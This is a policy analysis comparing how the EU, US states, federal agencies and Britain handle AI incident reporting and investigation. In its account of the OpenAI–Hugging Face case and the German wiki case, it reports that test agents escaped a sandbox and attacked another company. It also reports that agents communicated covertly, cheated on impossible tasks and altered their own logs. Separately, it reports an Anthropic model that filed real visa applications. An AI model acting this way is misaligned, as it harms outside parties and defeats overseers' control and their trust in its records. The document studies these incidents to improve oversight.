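The European Union's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or help run an electricity grid safely. Article 73 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. These authorities are the national regulators that keep unsafe products off the market. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts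 critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The same article requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. EU product law often works this way, because it makes manufacturers responsible for the safety of what they sell. The provider also knows how it built the system, often holds the logs, and can fix a fault sooner than an outsider could. But it has a lot to lose if it finds itself at fault. If loan software wrongly rejects hundreds of people, the provider may prefer to conclude that the bank set it up badly. The article does not require anyone independent to test that conclusion, or the provider to publish it.

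The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a product off the market. This deadline is meant for controlling the danger and is far too short for explaining it. The Act protects some of the evidence by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. At an air crash, by contrast, most changes to the site need permission.

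### Separate channels for hospitals, banks and power grids

Much of what goes wrong in these sectors will never enter the AI Act's reporting system. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the only serious incidents its provider has to report under the Act are breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws. The manufacturer instead reports deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device rules. It investigates them itself, and the medical device authority evaluates the result.

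A similar exception covers providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. In September 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance and asked for examples of how these duties overlap (*AI Act*, 2025). The draft applies the exception to finance and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). If a bank's own lending software failed and caused a major disruption, the bank would therefore report it to its financial supervisor. A software company that sold the same product to the bank might not qualify for the exception, because the financial rules put the reporting duty on the bank.

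These exceptions spare companies from reporting the same event twice but also limit what anyone can learn by comparing sectors. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident reported to them under the Act, so the Commission could look for patterns across Europe. These notifications would cover a medical device that discriminated against patients, but not one that misread their blood tests.

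Some failures may not reach any of these authorities. A tool that summarises patient records may count as administrative software, which is neither a medical device nor on the Act's list of high-risk systems. If it drops a digit from a dose, the hospital may record an ordinary medication incident without mentioning the tool.

### What the AI Office handles

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports directly from some companies. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to it "without undue delay", a duty quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice gives developers that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP.

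In July 2026 the European Union widened the AI Office's role through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The office now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk, its provider will report serious incidents to the office, which must pass the relevant information to a national authority. Sectoral authorities still supervise medical devices, critical infrastructure and most high-risk AI that financial institutions provide, even where one company made both the model and the system.

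The office has powers that many accident boards lack. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can order the company to give them access to an AI system and to preserve data the office may need, and the office can appoint outside experts to help. A company that refuses an inspection risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. The right of entry applies only within the EU, so it does not cover premises in California where a developer's engineers may work.

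The AI Office uses these powers to enforce the Act. It may open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it closes the case if it finds none. It must publish decisions that establish a breach or make a company's promises binding, but it has no duty to publish an account of what caused an incident. Company employees who speak to its inspectors are helping an authority that can fine their employer. The office could still learn a lot about causes through these investigations, but it has no mandate to act as a safety investigator.

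### When the duties begin

Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amendments did not postpone the chapter containing the reporting article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But they did postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has nothing to apply to before December 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the delayed rules.

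Even after those dates, the Act will cover an older system only if its maker significantly changes the design. A loan model that a bank bought in 2026 and left unchanged could therefore stay outside the reporting duty for as long as the bank uses it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users have until August 2030 to comply.

The duties of general-purpose model developers stayed on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. They began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. So at the end of 2026, the Act's working system for reporting incidents covers a handful of large developers and very few of the organisations that use their models.

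### State laws and federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked agencies to include AI in their plans for responding to cyber incidents and share more information about AI vulnerabilities. It did not propose an independent investigator.

California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced "frontier" models. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The state's attorney general can sue large developers that break the law for penalties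 of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

A developer's report must give the date and nature of the incident, but the law does not require anyone to establish why it happened. State officials can share the report with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies. The public cannot obtain it under California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The emergency office publishes only an annual summary. Secrecy may encourage developers to report candidly, but a hospital using the model involved would learn very little from a summary.

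The law also covers only extreme events. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It also includes the theft of a model or loss of control over one, if somebody is killed or injured as a result. Wrong answers from an AI model in routine use at a hospital or bank would rarely qualify.

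New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers less time to report a safety incident. They will have 72 hours after determining that one has occurred. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Like California's emergency office, it will receive reports about frontier models but have no duty to explain each incident.

Federal agencies do more in sectors that had safety regulators before AI arrived. A 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency publishes the crash data and can investigate possible defects. The NTSB can also investigate a crash, as it did in Tempe, but it investigates only a few.

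Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. As in Europe, the manufacturer must investigate each event. The FDA puts reports in a public database, so hospitals can look up failures of products they use. But the manufacturer writes the account of the cause, and the database excludes software that does not count as a medical device.

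### Britain's inspectors for self-driving vehicles

Britain has come closest to creating accident investigators specifically for AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. Their purpose under the Act is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of such vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They have legal powers to obtain evidence, so they can investigate without the manufacturer's permission.

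The inspectors can investigate a crash involving a car with driver assistance that a human must supervise, like the Tesla in the Williston crash, only if an authorised self-driving vehicle was also involved. The transport secretary both appoints the inspectors and authorises the vehicles, so an inquiry might have to criticise the department's own approval of a car. Britain's air, rail and marine branches are in a similar position but have built a reputation for independence. The new inspectors have not had that chance, because the government plans to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

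England also has the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) for healthcare. If the same speech model caused incidents in a hospital and a self-driving taxi, HSSIB could examine only the hospital incident and the vehicle inspectors only the taxi incident.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how these arrangements work in practice. The company was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. AI agents in the test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack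 to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility a few days later.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, and a spokesperson said it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies. California's law did not require a report. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion.

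SB 53 has one category of reportable incident that does not depend on actual harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and KQED takes this to exclude the OpenAI test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of the company. Even if the exemption did not apply, a regulator would have had to show the added risk of catastrophe.

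It is unclear whether European law required a report either. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty to report begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. If the law treats the two models separately, a company could have to report only a small part of an incident.

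California's attorney general announced an investigation into what OpenAI had done, and members of Congress demanded records from the company, with little success. The attorney general's job is to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and none of these officials had to find out how the incident happened and tell other developers, so that work fell to OpenAI and the people it chose to give access.

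### Three investigators and six days

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by three people. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the events they examined.

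The agreement allowed seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they concealed their actions or worked together. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also considered whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

The investigation's scope excluded much of what an accident board would want to know. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or how well the company had responded. They also left out earlier incidents during training and how training had led to this behaviour. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents were already communicating without permission in May, so an accident board would have asked who at the company knew and why testing continued. Nathan Calvin of the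 policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash did cover organisational failures.

Even within those limits, the inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. Other developers can act on this by checking their tests for impossible tasks before running thousands of agents on them.

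An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which could also explain why they accepted requests from unfamiliar agents. The investigators did not explore this possible cause because the agreement, made before they began, had put it out of scope.

The three gained more access as the inquiry went on, but only because OpenAI agreed to it. They had planned to spend two days at the company, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. They began with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. Wijk and colleagues say the wider data greatly strengthened the report, which they revised substantially after each return visit. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after the planned two days, as it was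 entitled to, the public would have had a much less detailed account.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. They could request more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

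The three investigators had far too much evidence to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000. A public investigator would need enough money to buy that much computing, and would preferably be able to choose among models from companies it was not investigating.

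OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model, and limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is valuable, but readers cannot check it.

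METR relies on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

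Despite all this, the inquiry was worth having. It was fast, the investigators understood the technology, and they published their doubts along with their findings. OpenAI published a separate report, which the investigators did not see in advance or check. The arrangement's weakness is that a company with more to hide could have refused the inquiry.

### A second incident and the gaps in reporting

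In September OpenAI confirmed another incident, which outside researchers had discovered. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other for two months. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, whose spokesman would not tell reporters when the report had arrived, according to TNW. The timing matters because the events took place in the spring and the law requires developers to report "without undue delay". But nobody has shown that the takeover did measurable harm, so it is not clear which deadline applied, if any.

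According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and that the company was working with dozens of regulators around the world. Some developers have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it covers only risks to national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how the agreement is used were unclear.

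GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined the state and European reporting rules that September. In its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara concludes that the rules do not reliably lead companies to report serious incidents, submit to independent investigation or share what they learn. The public knew about the recent cases only because researchers, government evaluators or the companies involved disclosed them.

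Kara makes seven recommendations, and most of them match a problem in the Hugging Face case. He wants developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such a rule would probably have closed the gap in California's law. He also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, because Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing where the attack came from. Specific rules on which data developers must keep would help later investigators, who cannot count on every company to save the right records.

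His proposal for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would make the biggest difference to who finds the causes. It would need careful drafting, because an investigator that the company hired and limited to seven questions might still count as independent. At a minimum, the law would have to let the investigator set the scope and publish without the company's approval.

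Kara would also test "safe harbours", legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Aviation protects witness statements for a similar reason, but a safe harbour for a whole company is harder to justify because it could shield managers who had ignored warnings. Protecting only the act of reporting would reduce that risk. Lastly, he wants developers to plan their fixes and share the lessons across the industry, and someone to check that the fixes are made. The EU's rules for air accidents require a reply to each recommendation, but no AI law described here has an equivalent.

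Kara bases his diagnosis on a small number of recent cases. These proposals are for companies that develop frontier models, and would do little about a hospital that installed a model badly or a bank that stopped checking its output. But investigators would have to search the developers' records to find many shared causes, so better access to those records would also help investigations of failures in hospitals and banks.

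The table shows who has which job in December 2026, with dates for duties that have not started.

| Incident | Who is told | Who investigates | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** high-risk AI system on the Act's own list (from December 2027) | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | The provider. Authorities can investigate breaches | Nobody has to publish the causes |
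| **EU:** medical device that uses AI | Medical device authority | The manufacturer, with the authority evaluating its work | The manufacturer issues a safety notice if it takes corrective action in the field |
| **EU:** major failure of a bank's own AI system | Financial supervisor | The bank | Nobody has to publish the causes |
| **EU:** highly capable general-purpose model | AI Office | The developer. The AI Office can investigate breaches | Nobody has to publish the causes |
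| **California:** critical safety incident with a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody has a specific duty | The office, in an annual summary |
| **New York:** safety incident with a frontier model (from January 2027) | The state | Nobody has a specific duty | No case-by-case account of causes |
| **US:** crash involving automated driving | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | The same agency for defects, and the NTSB if it chooses | The highway agency releases crash data, and the NTSB reports on its own cases |
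| **US:** medical device that uses AI | FDA | The manufacturer | The FDA, in a database of reports |
| **Britain:** incident involving an authorised self-driving vehicle (full scheme planned for 2027) | Transport authorities, under rules still to take effect | Inspectors under the 2024 Act | No reports yet |
| **England:** AI tool in a hospital | The medical device regulator, if the tool is a medical device | The hospital or manufacturer, and HSSIB if it chooses the topic | HSSIB, for its own inquiries |
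| **OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026** | EU authorities, law enforcement and other government bodies | OpenAI, and three outsiders with its consent. California's attorney general is investigating separately | OpenAI and the three outsiders, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

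## Should AI have one investigator, sector investigators or both?

Proposals for new AI safety bodies have multiplied since the attack on Hugging Face. Some would create a body to find the causes of incidents, but others would create a "safety board" that mainly checks models before release.

### Proposals for a central investigator

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016 to provide independent oversight of important algorithms. Reviewers would examine the plans for a system, inspectors would monitor it in use, and investigators would study any disaster, as the NTSB does. A board that did all three would know the systems well, but its investigators would sometimes have to criticise colleagues for approving a system that later failed.

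Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a narrower proposal in *The Guardian* in September 2026, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They want a federal body that investigates serious AI incidents and can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. It would have staff able to examine the systems involved and could bring in outside specialists such as METR, whose researchers worked on the Hugging Face inquiry only because OpenAI let them.

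Arnold and Llerena also suggest limits to protect developers. Investigations would begin only on clear triggers and cover only the incident itself, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face duplicate inquiries. The limit on scope would need careful wording so that investigators could still examine earlier warning signs, like those at OpenAI in May. The proposal also leaves open which agency should have priority when an AI system harms patients and a healthcare investigator already exists.

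Zaheed Kara, writing for GovAI, recommends mandatory independent investigations, which governments could assign to a central board, sectoral bodies or private firms. Illinois has joined California and New York in requiring reports from frontier developers, but none of the three laws specifies what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep, according to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026).

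### The bills in Congress

On 24 September 2026 two Democratic senators, Mark Warner of Virginia and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI safety board (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026). Five days later Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

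Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that the board would have sat under the Commerce Department and that developers would have had to share new models with the government before releasing them. Press accounts of the bill describe checks before release and do not mention inquiries into incidents. A bill that Warner published in July likewise puts its "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" in a section on testing frontier models before public release (U.S. Senate, 2026). A board with that job would be more like the officials who certify aircraft than like the NTSB. Its test results would be valuable evidence after an incident, but someone else would have to examine whether the board should have spotted the fault.

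Other bills rely on enforcement or private audits. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Any investigators in that department would work inside a regulator. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would have developers of frontier models audited by private firms licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department. A developer that failed to report a hazard its auditor had found would risk a $1 million penalty, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

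The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) followed in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Act shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require no actual harm. The Act would therefore collect reports of some of the near misses that California's law leaves out. But unlike an investigation, an audit starts from a company's practices rather than an event, so an auditor at a developer would have no reason to visit a hospital where a patient had died.

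Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it looked for the real one. In October, after this disclosure, a White House task force put a defence official in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for developers, which include preserving evidence, reconstructing what AI agents did and analysing root causes.

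These practices would improve the evidence, but the developers would still be investigating themselves. The guidance also focuses on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for and undermines the limits its operator has set. If a model misread a patient's blood test while doing its assigned job, that would not count as a control incident.

### The case for existing agencies

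*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) argues that the US government should rely on the agencies that already oversee each sector, at least in the near term. The paper is about regulation, but two of its reasons also apply to investigation. A new agency would probably need years to get its full budget and staff, while existing ones could start sooner. Teaching industry experts about AI is also likely to be easier than teaching AI specialists the details of many industries.

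A crash in Texas shows why knowledge of the sector is useful from the start. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pushed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the car's Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Someone had to establish what the driver had done before anyone could decide whether this was an AI incident. An investigator responsible only for AI would have had to take the case without knowing whether it fell within its remit.

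Corrigan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their approach. They studied the Federal Aviation Administration and concluded that its powers generally cover AI but that its rules on software, testing and training need updating. They expect many agencies to lack agreed ways of testing AI and staff who understand it. They also accept that some products, such as general chatbots, may not fall under any one agency. Existing agencies may not know what powers they have over AI. A presidential order in 2019 asked federal regulators to review those powers, and the health department was one of the few that responded.

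The argument from speed is weaker for investigation than for regulation. Every major sector has a regulator, but finance has no safety investigator to build on, and neither does healthcare in most countries. In those sectors, relying on existing agencies would mean embedding investigators in the regulator. Corrigan and colleagues add that central and sectoral approaches can coexist, and that most of the frameworks they reviewed combined them. Warner has supported both, planning to reintroduce a bill that addresses AI risk through financial regulators while he promoted a central board (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

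### The argument for one body

The best argument for a single standalone body has three premises:

1. Too few people can investigate an AI model for every sector to employ its own.
2. Some failures begin with a supplier, or in a product, that no sector's investigator can reach.
3. Regulators cannot credibly investigate failures to which their own decisions may have contributed.

AI specialists are in short supply, and sectors would need fewer of them if they shared. Suppose that each of six sectors has, on average, one serious AI case open at a time, and that each case occupies a team of three specialists. If cases arise independently, the number open in a sector follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. Two teams would then be enough 92% of the time, and three teams 98%. A sector that wanted to be covered at least 95% of the time would need three teams, so the six sectors would employ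 18 teams, or 54 specialists. If the sectors shared their specialists, the mean number of open cases would be 6, and ten teams, or 30 specialists, would be enough 96% of the time.

Sharing therefore cuts the number of specialists by almost half, which matters if only a few dozen suitable people will work for a government salary. However, the sectors could get the same saving from a pool that lends specialists to separate investigators. If a popular model failed in every sector at once, the pool would be short of people unless one team could examine the model for all the sectors.

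Gaps between jurisdictions are harder to deal with. If one company sells a general-purpose model and another builds it into a triage tool, a healthcare investigator may have no right to the first company's records. Parliament could give every sector's investigator that right, as European law gives air accident investigators a right to manufacturers' records. But six investigators might then demand the same logs on different terms, and incidents that belong to no sector would still have no investigator.

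Some incidents have no supplier to question. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting to cover open models, which anyone can download and run, as well as frontier models. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which open models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. If a similar worm infected a clinic and then an accountant's office, neither sector's investigator would clearly be responsible for the case. At least one body needs a general remit for such cases, even if sectoral bodies investigate all the others.

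The third premise, about regulators judging themselves, supports having an independent investigator but not one that covers every sector, since a body like HSSIB can be independent and cover only one. The same is true of the need for candour. Hoefer points out that a frank report on what failed, and when the company knew, helps to prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Engineers would have that in mind whether an AI regulator or a banking regulator interviewed them.

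Together, the premises justify sharing specialists, giving investigators access to suppliers and keeping investigators separate from regulators, but they don't justify having one organisation run every investigation.

### The argument for sectoral bodies

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Only people who know a sector can work out how an AI system came to cause harm there.
2. Adding AI specialists to investigators that already exist costs less than building a new body.
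3. A single body is easier for companies or politicians to capture, meaning to bend to their own interests.

Investigators need to know the sector to find local causes. An AI specialist can show that a tool ranked a patient too low, but may not realise that the ward used to have a second nurse who would have caught the error. A central body could hire former nurses and bank staff, much as the NTSB has an office for each mode of transport. But these specialists would make up a large part of its staff, and each group would need enough cases to keep its knowledge current.

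People who know a sector well also have blind spots, as the Scandinavian railway investigators did. A former nurse investigating a death might attribute it to a missing second check, a failure she has seen before, and not ask why the model's answers had changed that week. Sectoral bodies would therefore need AI specialists on the team from the start.

Whether the sectoral approach is cheaper depends on which investigative bodies a country already has. The NTSB spends about $340,000 per employee, including offices and support. At that rate, the 54 AI specialists in the earlier example would cost about $18 million a year and the shared pool of 30 about $10 million. But a central body that replaced the sectors' investigators would also need people who know the sectors, and ten for each of the six would cost about $20 million more. Where a body like HSSIB exists, these staff would duplicate its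 work. In finance, the government would have to pay for new investigators under either approach.

A central body risks capture by industry because it would recruit from a handful of AI companies and its staff might return to them. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the *FRONTIER Act* tries to address a similar risk among private auditors by having the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether they are still independent of the developers. Sectoral investigators have ties to their own industries, though, and someone who has spent 20 years in banking may find it easier to blame a software supplier than the bank. With several investigators, a company that had won over one would still face the others, but only if they were investigating the same failure.

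Politicians have targeted both broad bodies, such as Argentina's multimodal board, and narrow ones, such as HSSIB. Along with a basis in statute, fixed terms for board members, the power to choose cases and a right to publish would probably protect an investigator better than either a broad or a narrow remit.

### One faulty update, four designs

An invented incident shows how these arguments apply in practice. It takes place in a country five hours behind universal time, the standard that many computer systems use.

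On a Monday, a supplier updates an AI model that turns messages and records into data for other software. The new version assumes that any time without a stated zone is universal time, so it converts 2 p.m. to 9 a.m. The supplier missed the error because every record in its tests stated a time zone.

A hospital's triage tool, which another company built on the model, ignores blood tests more than four hours old. On Tuesday it ignores a worrying result that is only minutes old, and the patient dies in the queue. On Wednesday a bank's software sends out wage payments at 9 a.m. instead of 2 p.m., before the employers' money has arrived, so the bank rejects 40,000 payments. On Thursday the grid operator's software schedules power stations for noon when the country needs them for the evening peak. A controller notices and buys emergency power, avoiding a blackout. The supplier withdraws the update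 on Friday. The supplier normally deletes its detailed logs after 30 days.

The organisations' own practices also affected how much damage occurred. The hospital had stopped having a nurse check the tool's rankings, and nobody on duty at the bank had the authority to switch the software off. The grid operator, by contrast, still had a person check every schedule. The healthcare regulator had approved the triage tool without asking how its maker would test updates to the underlying model.

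The table shows how the incident would be handled under four designs, assuming that each investigator is competent and has the usual powers over organisations in its remit.

| | Embedded investigators only | Standalone sectoral bodies | One AI board | Sectoral bodies with a central technical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | Each organisation tells its own regulator | Each organisation tells its sector's investigator | Each organisation tells the board, if it realises that AI was involved | Each organisation tells its sector's investigator, which copies the report to the unit |
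| **Evidence** | Regulators get the customers' records but may have no power over the supplier | Three bodies make separate requests to the supplier | The board orders the supplier to keep its logs and the faulty version | The unit secures the supplier's evidence, and sector teams secure the rest |
| **Lead investigator** | One regulator for each case, and nobody for the whole | One body for each case, and nobody for the whole | The board | The healthcare body, because a patient died. The unit directs the work on the model |
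| **Expertise** | Strong on the sector, weak on AI models | Strong on the sector, uneven on AI models | Strong on AI models, weaker on wards, payments and grids | Strong on both, if the unit has people free |
| **Recommendations** | Regulators order changes in their own sectors | Three sets, which may conflict | One set, with more detail for the supplier than for its customers | One agreed set for the supplier and one for each sector |
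| **Publication** | Perhaps an enforcement decision | Three reports at different times | One report | Three sector reports and a shared technical report |

With embedded investigators only, the inquiry stops before anyone examines the model. The healthcare regulator finds that the hospital dropped a safety check, penalises it and closes the case. The banking regulator orders the bank to keep someone on duty who can stop the software. Both measures are sensible, and the regulators can impose them faster than an independent investigator could persuade anyone to act. But no regulator is responsible for the supplier, and nobody compares the three cases until the logs are gone. The healthcare regulator also has little incentive to publicise its own failure to ask about updates.

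Standalone sectoral bodies would get further. The healthcare investigator could criticise the regulator's approval of the tool, and all three could discover the five-hour error by comparing original records with the model's output. But this design fails because nobody leads the whole inquiry. Suppose the banking investigator gets the faulty version of the model first, under a confidentiality agreement that stops it from sharing its tests, so the others have to start again. The healthcare investigator then recommends that the supplier hold back every update for a month of testing, while the banking investigator wants security fixes within a day. Because the supplier sells the same model to both sectors, it can reasonably reply that it cannot follow both recommendations.

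A single AI board could connect the bank and grid cases by Thursday and order the supplier to preserve its evidence that day. But it would not hear about the hospital death. The triage tool carries another company's name, and the staff, who do not know that it contains an AI model, record the death as a delay in reading a blood test. Even if the board later found the case through the supplier's list of customers, its small healthcare team might attribute the death to the tool's failure and not discover that the hospital had dropped the nurse's check to save money. The board's report would prevent another time-zone error but might leave the ward just as exposed to other kinds of fault.

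The central technical unit deals with most of these problems because sector teams hear about the incidents and AI specialists examine the model once for everybody. It has two weaknesses. If the unit can only lend people and has no power to demand evidence, it must wait for a sectoral body to ask the supplier, which may take weeks. The unit may also disagree with the lead investigator. For example, its specialists might consider the supplier's tests the main cause, while the healthcare investigator might give more weight to the missing check. Specialists on loan would add little if they could be sent back for disagreeing.

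This design also requires sectoral bodies to which the unit can lend specialists. In England the unit could work with HSSIB, but the banking inquiry would fall to the regulators, whose own rules might be part of the problem. The government would have to create an independent investigator for finance or let the unit lead cases in sectors that had none. If the unit led cases, it would have to become a small investigator as well as a pool of specialists.

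The example favours central expertise because it was constructed so that the failures shared a cause. If the hospital's triage tool had failed only because staff entered the wrong settings, a healthcare investigator could have handled the case alone, and a central board would have added little beyond help with the software.

### Who leads, and on what terms

Investigators and regulators have had to share work for decades, and laws and agreements already settle many of the disputes between them. Most of the rules below come from law in the United States, which has several federal investigators with overlapping remits. The right-hand column adapts each rule to a system of sectoral bodies with a central AI unit.

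| Question | Existing rule | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads when two investigators have a claim? | The law on the US Chemical Safety Board gives the NTSB the lead on chemical releases related to transport | The investigator for the sector with the most serious harm leads. The unit leads if that sector has no independent investigator |
| Whose work comes first? | Except at sea, NTSB investigations have priority over those of other federal agencies, which may still investigate | The lead investigator decides the order of interviews and tests, and the others get copies of the evidence |
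| What if a regulator may be at fault? | The NTSB investigates a major shipping accident if it and the Coast Guard agree that the case raises significant issues about the Coast Guard's own safety work | An independent investigator leads, whether or not the regulator agrees |
| What if someone may have caused the incident deliberately? | The NTSB gives priority to the FBI if the attorney general finds signs of an intentional crime, but can continue its own inquiry | The police get priority, but both sides copy the logs before either runs tests |
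| Who decides on the causes? | Other agencies may take part in an NTSB investigation but not in its decision on probable cause | The lead investigator and the unit decide. Regulators and companies comment on the draft |
| Who pays for borrowed staff? | European air investigators help their counterparts in other countries free of charge as far as possible | The unit pays its specialists and keeps them on the case until the report is finished |

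Investigators need to settle these questions before an incident. European law requires air accident investigators to make advance arrangements with courts, aviation regulators and other authorities. These must cover access to the site, the preservation of evidence, the exchange and proper use of information, regular briefings and a way to resolve conflicts. An agreement for AI incidents could use almost the same list, with access to the supplier's computer systems replacing access to the site.

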